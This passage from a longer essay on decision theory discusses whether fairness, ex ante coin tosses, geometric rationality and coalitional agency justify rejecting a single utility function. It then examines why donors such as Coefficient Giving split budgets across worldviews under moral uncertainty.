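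|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 periods, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 periods, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first period loses less than 0.1% of the value it could have had, and the agent's later tastes still eventually prevail. But the agent abandons its original plan to work forever at some point, so a trader who knew when this would happen could sell it a commitment to work and later charge it to be released.

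## Does fairness give a reason to reject a single utility function?

Two people want the last place on a course and have equally strong claims to it. Tossing a coin seems better than simply giving the place to either of them. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used a case of this kind as an objection to Harsanyi's theorem, because a weighted sum of utilities never ranks the toss above both alternatives.

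Suppose the place is worth 10 units to whoever gets it. Giving it to the first person produces utilities of (10, 0), giving it to the second produces (0, 10), and a fair coin toss produces expected utilities of (5, 5). With weights w1 and w2, the three options score 10·w1, 10·w2 and 5·w1 + 5·w2. The toss's score is always the average of the other two, so it can tie with them but can't beat both.

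Adding a dislike of inequality doesn't make the agent prefer the toss. If the agent subtracts half the gap between the two people from their total, giving the place to either person scores 10 − 5 = 5, and so does the toss, because someone still ends up with nothing however the coin lands. Diamond's objection is about *ex ante* fairness, which is fairness in people's chances before the result is known, rather than in what they end up with. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* points out that several leading economic models of fairness don't reflect this concern when expected utility theory extends them to lotteries.

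### The axiom that the toss breaks

Preferring the toss violates the independence axiom. If the agent thinks the two direct gifts, A and B, are equally good, independence requires a half-and-half mix of A and B to be as good as a half-and-half mix of B with itself. The first mix is the fair toss and the second is B, so the toss must be exactly as good as B.

Diamond's case challenges only Harsanyi's premise that an agent acting for both claimants must maximise expected utility. It is compatible with his other premises, that each claimant maximises expected utility and that the agent is indifferent whenever both claimants are. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence* shows that even very weak notions of ex ante fairness are inconsistent with the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

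In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler defends the axioms by offering other explanations for the appeal of the coin toss. One is that a coin is the obvious way to break a tie, and an expected-utility maximiser may break ties however it likes. Another is that a coin stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend, but that gives an unbiased arbitrator no reason to use it.

A small change to the example shows that breaking ties can't fully explain the coin toss. If the place is worth 10.1 units to the first person and 10 to the second, equal weights no longer produce a tie, and the first person gets it for certain. Someone who tossed the coin out of fairness would probably still want to toss it, since a 1% difference hardly seems enough to deny the second person any chance.

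Peitler suggests that fairness could instead mean giving each person's interests equal consideration, which doesn't require equal results. He cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of cases. But arbitrators usually judge which party has the better claim, so the figure is weak evidence of what they should do when the claims are equal.

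### The mother and the second toss

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a household version of the example. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child. Her daughter wins, and her son asks for another toss. A minute ago the mother preferred tossing to giving her daughter the treat, and she seems to have the same two options now. If she considers only what can still happen, she should toss again, and she could keep tossing forever, like the person with the £100 voucher.

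Critics conclude that such preferences are dynamically inconsistent and make her exploitable. If she would pay 10p for a toss, someone who owned the only coin could charge her 10p every time. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports the charge that people like her end up "making book against themselves", and quotes Machina's reply. He argues that the charge assumes *consequentialism*, the principle that only the outcomes still ahead should affect a choice. This principle is a version of separability for choices over time, and people who reject expected utility already deny separability. Gustafsson's money pump for incomplete preferences needed a similar assumption.

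The mother can therefore refuse a second toss because her son has already had an even chance. She refuses out of the same concern for fairness that led her to toss the coin. A plan to toss again if her son lost the first toss would have given him a 75% chance of the treat and her daughter 25%.

One argument against preferences like the mother's is that people who have them end up badly off by their own standards. According to *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), this argument can't show that their behaviour is irrational if they value certain prospects in their own right, as the mother values an even chance. Her set of outcomes may be less valuable by someone else's standard, but she got the fair procedure she wanted.

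However, the mother needs some rule about which earlier chances count. Suppose she gives the treat to her elder child and explains that each of them had an even chance of being born first. The younger child would have good reason to object, even though he once faced that risk. A coin toss held for this treat, with both children's agreement, seems to count in a way that birth order doesn't. Machina's reply allows for such distinctions but doesn't specify them.

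People's sense of fairness also doesn't always match the mother's. In a raffle with equal numbers of red and blue tickets, one household has all the red ones and you decide who gets the blue ones. Giving them all to a second household makes the chances equal. But if you then learn that the winning ticket is blue, the second household is certain to win, and you may want to split the blue tickets evenly between the two. If you do, the first household had a 75% chance from the start, like the son who gets a second toss.

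*When Fairness Isn't Fair* found in a laboratory experiment that this kind of reversal was the most common pattern. Subjects chose the option that was fair in advance, then switched once they knew more. To test whether the switch was a lapse, the researchers looked at whether subjects wanted to commit themselves and what they planned to do in each contingency. Someone who regards a future switch as a mistake should want to prevent it. The results strongly supported the alternative explanation, that subjects were consistent over time but cared about more than consequences. This gives Machina's reply some support, since people who violate consequentialism can still follow a plan. But many of these subjects planned to switch, which is roughly what the mother refuses to do.

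### Counting the toss as part of the outcome

A defender of expected utility can accept the mother's preference by describing outcomes more fully. In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai suggested that if fairness is one of his values, a function of outcomes might not be able to represent it. Someone replied with the example of giving the last candy to Alice or Bob. "Alice gets the candy because I chose her" and "Alice gets the candy because she won a coin toss" are different histories of the world, so a single utility function can assign them different values.

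If a history in which the mother gives the candy directly is worth 10 and one in which she tosses a coin for it is worth 11, whichever child gets the candy, then the toss is worth 11 for certain and she prefers it to either direct gift. This preference doesn't violate independence, because the toss leads to different histories from the direct gifts and so is no longer a mixture of them. She can also give a lower value to histories in which she tosses again for the loser, and then she has no reason to agree to a second toss.

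But this move can excuse any choices. The professor who paid $60 for swaps that ended with the original contract could claim that contract A after three swaps is a different outcome from contract A before them. If every difference in history may count, no pattern of choices can violate the axioms, so the axioms no longer give anyone a reason to choose differently. The axioms also require the agent to rank some strange prospects, such as Alice being certain to get the candy by winning a fair toss, which is impossible.

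A defender could allow only differences that matter for some good reason. Having had an equal chance plausibly qualifies, unlike having swapped contracts three times. But the axioms can't determine which differences qualify. Someone has to decide first that fairness is a good reason, which is what Diamond's objection was about.

Peitler's point that people may care about the procedure gives a narrower version of this reply. The loser of a public toss may be less unhappy than someone who was passed over, and the winner may enjoy the prize more. If the toss adds 1 unit for each person, its expected utilities are (6, 6), which sum to 12, more than the 10 from either direct gift. To test whether we value the toss for itself, Peitler asks us to imagine that the arbitrator tosses the coin in secret. A secret toss seems less attractive, which suggests that some of the appeal of a public toss comes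 from how people experience the procedure. But a secret toss still seems to have some value to many people, and Peitler leaves readers to judge whether that is enough to give up the axioms.

Putting the toss into the outcome has a further cost for anyone who relies on the separating-line proof. The proof needs a toss between two policies to be exactly halfway between them on both utility functions. Suppose both sides get the extra unit only when their overall chances are equal:

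| Option | Expected U1 | Expected U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize to the first side | 10 | 0 |
| Prize to the second side | 0 | 10 |
| Fair toss | 6 | 6 |
| Toss that favours the first side 3 to 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The biased toss is Pareto-optimal, because every option that is better for one side is worse for the other. An agent that chose it would therefore waste nothing, but wouldn't maximise any weighted sum of U1 and U2. If the weights add up to 1, the biased toss scores at least as much as the fair toss only when U1 has a weight of 0.7 or more, and at least as much as giving the prize to the first side only when U1 has a weight of 0.5 or less.

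Stiennon agreed that his theorem has to exclude such cases. He proposed assuming that the agent has some source of randomness that its utility functions don't depend on. He illustrated this by treating the agent and one fair coin as though they were outside the world, so that the agent can't have preferences about how it decides. Another commenter suggested that risk aversion and thrill-seeking might also make values depend on probabilities. The theorem can accommodate ordinary risk aversion, since the numbers assigned to outcomes can reflect it, but Stiennon conceded that it doesn't apply to people who enjoy an outcome more because it was left to chance.

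The defender of a single utility function therefore can't use both arguments together. If the coin toss is part of the outcome, a single function can include fairness, but Stiennon's theorem no longer shows that it must be a weighted sum of the two original ones. If the toss is not part of the outcome, the theorem applies, but only by assuming that neither original function depends on the toss.

### Multiplying instead of adding

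Scott Garrabrant has proposed *geometric rationality*, in which an agent can prefer a toss without describing outcomes differently. It weakens the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms by giving up independence. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, which explains his posts, builds such an agent from small pieces. For two sides with equal weight, the agent works out each side's expected utility and takes the *geometric mean* of the two, which is the square root of their product. A larger product has a larger square root, so the agent can just maximise the product.

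| Option | Expected U1 | Expected U2 | Sum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize to the first side | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prize to the second side | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair toss | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Toss that favours the first side 3 to 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 18.75 | 4.33 |

The sum is the same for all four options, while the product is highest for the fair toss. Maximising the product gives the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero. The agent multiplies expected utilities; if it multiplied the utilities within each outcome instead, the toss would score zero.

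The agent tosses a coin when the good is hard to divide and a compromise would be worth less to each side than an even chance of the whole. It would prefer the toss to a compromise worth (4, 4), whose product is 16, but it would adopt the earlier joint plan worth (7, 7), whose product is 49, rather than toss.

The choice of zero matters here, as the disagreement point did for Abdullah. If we add 10 to U1, the first side has 10 units without the prize and 20 with it. If it has a probability q of winning, the product becomes

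(10 + 10q) · 10(1 − q) = 100(1 − q²),

which is highest when q is zero. The second side therefore gets the prize for certain. Between two people this could be reasonable, for example if the first already has a place on another course.

### Making up for luck that never came

Fairness can affect choices even without a lottery. Suppose the two firms with a shared machine must choose between two schedules for next month. Schedule A is worth 6 units to the first firm and 2 to the second, while schedule B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 12 and 24, so the firms choose B, and no lottery between the schedules would give a higher product.

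Now suppose there is an even chance that a large order will arrive, which the firms would have to accept. It would be worth 12 units to the second firm and nothing to the first. The firms agree in advance on a schedule to use if the order doesn't arrive.

| Policy | First firm expects | Second firm expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order if it arrives, otherwise A | 3 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
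| The order if it arrives, otherwise B | 2 | 9 | 11 | 18 |

The product now favours A. Both policies mix a schedule with the same order in the same proportion, so independence requires the firms to prefer B, as they did before. But they prefer A, because the second firm gets everything if the order arrives, and the first firm should have something in return if it doesn't.

If the order never comes, the second firm will point out that B is the fairer schedule for the month ahead. The firms would then face the mother's problem. Suppose they have arranged schedule A and a contractor offers to change it to B for a fee of 0.1 units from each firm. If they judge the schedules afresh, the change raises the product from 12 to about 23, so they accept. But they could have planned on B from the start without paying the fee. They avoid this loss by keeping their original agreement, which still counts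 the chance the second firm had of getting the order.

A defender of the sum has a good reply if the units are money and the firms can pay each other. The firms could always use B when the order fails, and the second firm could pay the first an average of 1.5 units. They would then expect 3.5 and 7.5, which is better for both than 3 and 7. Fairness would then affect who pays whom, and the firms could still use the sum to choose the schedule. The case for choosing A holds only if the first firm can't be compensated in this way.

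Even without payments, the firms' behaviour doesn't refute the theorem about waste. With weights of 7 to 3 in favour of the first firm, A maximises the weighted sum when the order doesn't arrive. With weights of 3 to 2, B maximises it when no order is in prospect. Each policy is Pareto-optimal and maximises some weighted sum, but no single pair of weights leads to both choices. Likewise, a fair toss for a prize always ties for the highest sum under some pair of weights, as with the paperclips and staples.

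Diamond's objection has limited force against an agent that chooses one policy for its whole life. It gives the agent a reason not to fix the weights before it knows what each side stands to gain or lose. Once the agent has found a fair policy, it can still act on a weighted sum, provided it also tosses any coins the policy requires.

### Goals as members of a coalition

Richard Ngo has tried to turn these ideas into a general account of agents. His post *Coalitional agency* is part of a series about whether AI systems' goals will become simpler as the systems become more intelligent, until each system maximises a single thing. He suggests that this might not happen if an agent's goals behave like *subagents*, parts with their own interests that bargain with one another. A goal that was influential early on could secure a lasting share of control, even if more capable subagents appear later.

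Ngo says Garrabrant has argued persuasively that the result of such bargaining need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ngo's other evidence is mostly analogy. He describes himself as an agent who respects the wishes of his younger selves, and compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances their rights against central power. In both cases he feels that keeping the old bargain has "normative force".

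The hardest problem for Ngo is that nothing outside the agent enforces these bargains. A later self may find that an earlier one made a foolish commitment, and the earlier self could not have predicted whether the later one would keep it. Ngo suggests that an agent who breaks its past commitments has little reason to expect its future selves to keep the ones it makes now. He also thinks old wishes are often easy to satisfy, because a more capable agent has more resources. These are reasons to keep a bargain that is useful or takes few resources, but they are weaker when the commitment takes many resources and the agent can distinguish it from the ones it wants its future selves to keep.

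Ngo calls the account speculative and vague, and he hasn't yet found an axiom to replace independence. He lists several possible ways to formalise it, including the negotiable reinforcement learning agents that Critch studied. Critch proved that these agents maximise a weighted sum of utilities whose weights shift with the evidence, so a coalition of goals may behave much like an expected-utility maximiser.

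Ngo worries that a coalition in which every subagent has a say in every decision will gradually become dysfunctional, as large organisations sometimes do. One remedy he considers is to draw clear boundaries between the subagents' responsibilities. Giving each subagent its own budget is a simple way to do that, but it brings back the waste that bargaining was supposed to remove. A commenter replied that subagents may find ways around such boundaries, and that letting them all take part in decisions might help them reach productive compromises.

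### Fairness between one person's values

In Diamond's example, the person who doesn't get the place has a complaint, but because a coin toss decided the matter, we can reply that their claim counted for as much as the winner's. It is hard to find anyone with a similar complaint when Alice chooses between her two moral theories.

Suppose Alice has a £20 voucher that she can spend only on a meal or only on bed nets. Tossing a coin would give each theory an even chance, but a theory isn't harmed when she acts on its rival. If she buys the meal and the theory that favours the nets is correct, the children who would have slept under the nets lose out, and that theory already takes their interests into account. They gain nothing from that theory having had a fair chance. Alice might owe these children some form of fairness, but then she should consider their claims directly, which is different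 from giving U1 and U2 equal chances.

Some people have two aims of their own, such as raising a family and writing music, and feel that it would be wrong to neglect either. This feeling is usually a wish for a balanced life rather than for fairness between values. A person who wants both wouldn't be satisfied with a coin toss that gave her one and ruled out the other, however fair the odds. She can express her wish with a single utility function that gives a higher value to lives containing both, as with survival in the food-and-water example. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's donors, who would rather divide their money than hold a lottery, may want something similar, since a lottery would already give each theory a fair chance.

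The analogy with separate people is stronger between a person's earlier and later selves. A woman who promises herself at thirty that she will stop working at sixty, and makes sacrifices for it, may feel at sixty that she owes something to her earlier self, who made those sacrifices and can no longer speak up for what she was promised. Even here it is unclear whether she owes this to someone else or just has reasons to be a person who keeps her resolutions.

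Fairness applies in full to the two firms, because each can lose from the other's gains and can refuse to join an arrangement that gives it no chance of benefiting. An agent acting for both therefore has a reason to choose its weights fairly, and to toss a coin when it can't divide a benefit. When both functions belong to one person, anyone who appeals to fairness has to identify someone who would have a complaint if the agent always favored the same function, perhaps an earlier self or another person affected by the choice.

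## Why do some donors still keep separate budgets?

Sempere's argument about green and red budgets criticizes Open Philanthropy, which has divided its money between different outlooks on what matters since at least 2016. The foundation became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and the next month Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, announced a new explanation of the practice. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the foundation directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year. It has explained at length why it splits its money, and philosophers have added other reasons.

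### How the foundation divides its money

In 2016, Open Philanthropy defined a *worldview* as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about morality, facts, or method, such as how far to trust a calculation built on guesses. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists the four worldviews that guide it now. They favour measurable gains in wellbeing (often for very poor people), the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as humans.

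In 2018, Open Philanthropy set out a plan to divide its capital into buckets. It expected to put at least half into projects that might improve the long-term future, and about 10% into "straightforward charity", which in practice meant charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on scientific research and policy, partly to build expertise that would be useful under any worldview. Staff would write down the division they preferred and discuss their disagreements, but the funders, Good Ventures, would make the final decision. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* says that such questions have no "right" answers and that the funders are trying to understand their own intuitions better.

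Each bucket has its own benchmark. The foundation makes a long-term grant if, by long-term standards, the grant is better than the last dollar the foundation would otherwise spend from the same bucket. Staff don't have to compare the grant with one for malaria. Before 2018, the foundation used a single benchmark for everything.

Coefficient Giving still supports the charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell reports that the foundation has committed $175 million to its recommendations for 2026, which will probably be a little over 10% of the foundation's giving that year. One reason for the renewal was a new estimate that GiveWell's recommendations have to be about as cost-effective as the foundation's other global health projects. That estimate compares projects within one worldview, so it is compatible with separate budgets.

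### No common scale

The foundation splits its budget mainly because it doesn't know how to compare the worldviews. Its 2016 figures for malaria and chickens show how much the comparison matters. GiveWell estimated that about $100 of malaria nets would save one year of human life. Open Philanthropy estimated that a dollar spent on corporate campaigns would spare over 200 hens from cages. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. With constant returns, a donor should give everything to hens if a hen-year is worth more than 1/10,000 of a human year, and everything to nets if it is worth less.

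A donor who is unsure about the value of a hen-year could try taking an average. Suppose she gives 50% probability to the view that a hen-year is worth 1% of a human year, and 50% to the view that hens count for almost nothing, with a human year worth a billion hen-years. The 2018 plan describes two ways of averaging, which lead to opposite conclusions:

| What has the same value on both views | Average value of a human year | Better use of a dollar |
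|---|---|---|
| A human year | 200 hen-years | Hens, by a factor of 50 |
| A hen-year | About 500 million hen-years | Nets, by a factor of 50,000 |

The donor's beliefs are the same in both rows. Open Philanthropy found the first method more intuitive, because more seems to be at stake if animals count, but it had no clear principle for choosing between the two methods.

Sempere advised funders to ask themselves directly how much they value each outcome. People can try to estimate values by introspection, much as they estimate probabilities. Defenders of splitting reply that this assumes a funder has a single coherent value system, when it may have several and no best way to combine them. Coefficient Giving similarly thinks its worldviews differ on what kind of thing matters, as well as how much. It calls this position controversial and accepts that splitting will fail to maximise its impact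 by any single standard.

The lack of a common scale is a good reason not to give everything to one worldview, but it doesn't justify refusing a change that is better by the standards of both, such as Sempere's swap between green and red years. Splitting also still requires some weighing of the worldviews, since someone has to decide that one bucket gets half the money and another a tenth.

The foundation also keeps its budgets less separate than this defence suggests. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the Coefficient Giving letter that it has historically tried to equalise the returns on the last dollar within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. Equalising returns between work on chickens and work on children requires at least a rough exchange rate between the two.

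Open Philanthropy didn't think splitting made sense for a person giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. But such a person has no better way to compare hens with humans than a foundation does, so if the lack of a common scale were enough to justify splitting, it would justify it for her too.

Some people disregard animals because they distrust calculations that multiply one guess by another. The foundation also worries that using such a calculation to weigh their distrust would assume they are wrong. This is a fair objection to averaging, but dividing the budget isn't neutral either, since a person with those doubts might not want to spend anything on hens.

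### Outlier opportunities

The 2018 plan also appeals to what it calls the "outlier opportunities" principle. If a donor takes two worldviews seriously and can do an unusually large amount of good by the standards of one while giving up only a modest, ordinary amount by the standards of the other, she should take the opportunity.

In the plan's example, a donor has $100 million. A dollar given to cage-free campaigns improves 1,000 chicken-years, while GiveWell's top charities need $500 to improve one human year by the same amount. The donor values a chicken-year at 0.5% of a human year, so a dollar spent on chickens is worth 5 human years, 2,500 times what it would achieve at the top charities. She then hears of a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That is 1,000 times what the top charities achieve, but less than half of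 what the chicken campaigns do. Open Philanthropy sees a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway.

Someone who shares that intuition doesn't need two budgets. The treatment is better than the campaigns if a chicken-year is worth less than 0.2% of a human year, and the campaigns are better than the top charities if it is worth more than 0.0002%. With any value between those two, a donor with a single utility function would fund the treatment and then spend the rest on the campaigns. Her wish to fund the treatment may only show that 0.5% was too high.

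An even split would also fund the treatment, but it would leave $49 million in the human bucket for the usual charities. That money would improve 98,000 human-years; spent on the campaigns, it would have improved 49 billion chicken-years. The outlier principle does not justify this part of the budget. The foundation suggests that the first dollars spent on any worldview may be an outlier, because they pay for staff who can find its best projects. If so, the principle supports a minimum budget for each worldview, but not a fixed percentage.

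### Shares in proportion to confidence

Kaczmarek and colleagues think a donor who is torn between two moral theories should divide her money in proportion to her confidence in each. Their example is Jane, who is about to give away her fortune. Under one theory she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and under the other she should support local soup kitchens.

The main alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An act's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for it according to that theory. The donor weights these values by her confidence in each theory and chooses the act with the highest total. Suppose Jane has 60% confidence in the first theory, on which deworming is five times as choiceworthy per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40% in the second, on which the ratio is reversed. A dollar for deworming scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and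 a dollar for soup kitchens scores 2.6, so she should give everything to deworming. If her confidence in the first theory fell from 51% to 49%, she should switch from giving everything to deworming to giving everything to soup kitchens.

MacAskill and colleagues support this method by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where maximising expected value is the standard approach. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that gamblers at a casino can measure every outcome in dollars, while moral theories may share no unit. They also think someone torn between theories should look for the best compromise between them, not the best gamble.

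Proportionality works for Jane because money is divisible and neither charity interferes with the other. It can't be applied to the choice of whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, because she can't carry out 10% of a push for a theory in which she has 10% confidence. In other cases it leads to terrible choices. Suppose 10 giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Jane's confidence is split equally between a theory on which all the animals count the same and one on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

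| Action | All animals count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each theory controls half the bricks and follows its own recommendation, Jane partly blocks both shafts and kills every animal. If that result is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to block neither shaft, because 16 × 8 is larger than the product for any other action.

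Even when money can be divided, a donor must decide whether to count only her own or other donors' as well. Suppose she is equally confident in two worldviews, but other philanthropists already put 99% of their money behind the first. She might split her own money equally, or give it all to the second to bring the world's spending closer to an equal split. The 2018 plan mentions balancing out other philanthropists as one possible rule. The idea that resources should follow confidence doesn't settle which rule is right.

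### Theories with enormous stakes

Separate budgets also protect a donor from theories such as exponential utilitarianism, which dominate a face-value sum only because they imply very high stakes. Plant thinks this is why maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to push people towards a "fanatical" focus on the long-term future, whereas bargaining between theories would justify something like worldview diversification.

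A donor can get the same protection by putting the theories on a common scale first, for instance by equalising their ranges or variances. The two remedies differ in how they treat the less likely theory. With constant returns, the results are as follows:

| Rule | Share for a 1% theory with 10,000 times the usual stakes | Share for a 40% theory against a 60% theory with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|
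| Weighted sum at face value | Everything | Nothing |
| Weighted sum after equalising the stakes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Proportional budgets | 1% | 40% |

Proportional budgeting is the only one of these rules that gives something to every theory. But if the 1% theory is true, the donor will have spent 99% of her money on things that matter far less.

Open Philanthropy didn't want to ignore stakes completely. Its 2018 plan considers a donor with 80% confidence in one worldview and 20% in another, where the second, if correct, offers opportunities 1,000 times as good. Maximising expected value at face value would give the second worldview the whole budget, while dividing the money in proportion to confidence would give it 20%. Open Philanthropy expected to settle somewhere in between. It favoured a large budget for the long-term future partly because so much seemed to be at stake there, although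 the plan's author was personally sceptical of the population ethics most favourable to that conclusion. If higher stakes can increase one worldview's share, the others keep their budgets only to the extent that the donor chooses to limit the increase.

### Guarding against the worst case

Another defence is that a donor could be badly wrong about how much good a cause does. Suppose a donor has $100 for two causes. A dollar produces between 0 and 6 units of good in the first and between 0 and 4 in the second, with every value equally likely. The averages are 3 and 2, so she maximises expected good by giving everything to the first cause.

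She might instead minimize her largest possible *regret*, the difference between what she achieves and what she could have achieved had she known the true values. If she gives $x to the first cause, her regret is largest either when the first cause is worthless and the second produces 4 units per dollar, so she loses 4x, or when the second is worthless and the first produces 6, so she loses 6(100 − x). The larger of these losses is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when x is 60. Giving $60 to the first cause and $40 to the second limits her regret to 240 units, compared with 400 if she gives everything to the first. Decision theorists call this rule *minimax regret*.

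The upper limits largely determine the result, and a donor has little evidence about them. If she decides that the second cause might produce 4,000 units per dollar instead of 4, the first cause's share drops from 60% to about 0.15%. A theory with enormous stakes then gets nearly all the money, however unlikely it is. The rule also requires measuring both causes in the same units, so a donor who splits because she has no common scale can't use it.

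Risk aversion is a related reason for splitting. A donor could count each further unit of good for less than the last, which would give her a single utility function that favours spreading her money. But when other people's lives are at stake, maximising such a function can lead her to choose an option that all of them would reject. If she maximises the square root of the number of lives saved, she prefers saving one of three people, chosen at random, to a 40% chance of saving all three. Each of the three would prefer the gamble, because it raises their chance of survival from a third to 40%.

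Coefficient Giving doesn't split its budget for this reason. It says that donors should aim for the largest expected impact and can take bigger risks than investors, because donors have no equivalent of going bankrupt. But it does value variety as a way to learn. If a foundation backs ten independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, it has about a 65% chance of at least one success, and if all ten fail, it has some evidence that its judgement is poor. If it backs only one such project, the project will probably fail and the foundation will learn very little.

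### Diminishing returns and the cost of comparing

In its 2016 account, Open Philanthropy also gave diminishing returns as a reason, which doesn't depend on moral uncertainty. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a certain sum does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. If ten times that sum does only twice as much good, putting it all into the best worldview produces 2 × 5 = 10 units, while dividing it equally produces 5 + 9 = 14.

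This supports spreading the money, but not equal or fixed budgets. If a tenfold increase in money always doubles the good it does, a donor who maximises the total good would give about 53% to the best worldview and about 5% to each of the others, which would produce nearly 15.7 units of good. She would also change the shares whenever the opportunities changed.

The foundation's argument from a *veil of ignorance* also depends on diminishing returns. Suppose ten people have different values, and one of them, chosen at random, will receive a fortune. If the winner spends it all on her own cause, she gets 2 units of what she values, so each person can expect 0.2 units on average. If they agree in advance that the winner will divide the money equally between all ten causes, each is sure of 1 unit. All ten would sign that agreement beforehand, even though the winner will get half of what she could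 have had. With constant returns, the winner could get 10 units by spending everything on her own cause, so each person's expected result would be 1 unit with or without the agreement.

Separate budgets also reduce the need to compare grants across causes. Open Philanthropy found it impractical to compare every grant with the options in all other causes, because different specialists know about the grant and the alternatives. Stable budgets let specialists plan, build relationships and make most decisions themselves. The foundation may spread budget changes, especially cuts, over several years.

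A donor with a single utility function would also have these good reasons to keep budgets. A company that cares only about profit still gives each department an annual budget. Its managers set the budgets by comparing departments and revise them when the comparison changes, so they make one comparison a year instead of thousands.

More research may also fail to settle the comparison. The foundation's report followed a long investigation into which animals matter morally, but its author wasn't comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses about their relative weights. A donor in this position can reasonably stop looking for an exact exchange rate between chickens and children, while still looking for improvements that don't need one.

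### Separate budgets with trade

Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that plain proportionality is too rigid, so they add trade. In their *moral marketplace*, as in Plant's earlier version, each theory's representatives start with a proportional share and can then bargain. Jane's representatives have nothing to gain from a deal, so she divides her money proportionally. If two representatives' favourite projects cancel each other out, both can support a third, as Rebecca and Christopher did with Oxfam. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also allows trade, and considers contracts about the future and changes in the donor's confidence.

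Trade can also help when one side's work harms the other's cause. People often eat more meat as they become richer, so a project that reduces poverty might increase factory farming. Suppose a poverty side and an animal side have $100 each. With its $100, the poverty side's favourite project produces 10 units of benefit for people but harms animals by 4 units. An alternative produces 9 units per $100 and does no harm. The animal side's own projects produce 10 units per $100, so without a deal, animals end up with 6. If the animal side pays the poverty side $12 to choose the alternative, people get 112 × 0.09 = 10.08 units and animals get 88 × 0.1 = 8.8, so both sides gain.

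Many pairs of worldviews offer few opportunities for such deals. Projects that help future generations and projects that help chickens benefit different groups, so there may rarely be a joint project that is at least half as good, by each worldview's standards, as the best project for that worldview alone. If the harm runs in only one direction, the worldview behind it gives no reason to stop unless the other's budget is large enough to pay for stopping.

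Loans and bets don't require a joint project, since each side can spend the money on its own favourites at a different time. But the borrower or loser must pay later, when it may face a new emergency. A donor who controls both budgets can enforce payment, but her confidence in the two worldviews may have changed by then. Suppose the animal side lends $50 to the catastrophe side, and the donor then loses most of her confidence in the animal worldview. If she cancels the debt, the loan was a bad deal for the animal side. If she honours it, she gives $50 to a worldview she now thinks is probably wrong.

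The 2018 plan also considers "fairness agreements", deals that the worldviews would have made before anyone knew which opportunities existed. For instance, the side concerned with the long-term future might get extra money if the risk of civilisational collapse turned out to be higher than expected, and the other side might get extra if it was lower. Such deals would direct money to worldviews with surprisingly good opportunities by their own standards, without a common scale for comparing them. But nobody made these deals, so the donor has to decide what each side would have expected and what terms it would have accepted. Open Philanthropy said it was quite unsettled about how to do this. According to the Coefficient Giving letter, the foundation still faces some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews.

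### What trade leaves of the split

If the two sides share their beliefs and trade until no further deal would benefit both, their combined policy is Pareto-optimal. The theorem Armstrong and Stiennon described implies that this policy maximises some weighted sum of the two utility functions, at least if the donor can randomise. The starting shares affect the weights but don't fully determine them.

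Suppose green now owns 30% of the foundation's yearly $100, and red owns 70%. As before, a dollar produces 3 green or 1 red in year 1, and 1 green or 3 red in year 2. The table compares three outcomes, two of which involve trade.

| Arrangement | Green's money in year 1 | Green's money in year 2 | Total green | Total red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | $30 | $30 | 120 | 280 |
| Nash solution | $80 | Nothing | 240 | 320 |
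| Competitive market | $100 | Nothing | 300 | 300 |

In both deals, green gives red its $30 from year 2. In return, green gets $50 of red's year 1 money under the Nash solution and $70 in a competitive market, where $70 is the price at which supply and demand match. Both deals are better for each side than no trade. The Nash deal maximises a sum in which one red counts as much as three greens, while the market deal maximises one that weights them equally. The moral marketplace is inspired by markets but uses the Nash solution, so it would favour red more than an actual market would.

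After complete trade, the donor therefore behaves like someone who maximises a weighted sum, as long as everything goes as the sides expected. If it doesn't, the shares still matter. Suppose a dollar for red in year 1 turns out, before the sides trade, to produce 4 units instead of 1. A donor who had already adopted equal weights would give red all the money in both years and green nothing. If the sides still own their shares, green can produce 120 units without red's help and won't accept less. A Nash bargain from that starting point gives green about 139 units and red 515, compared with 700 for red under equal weights.
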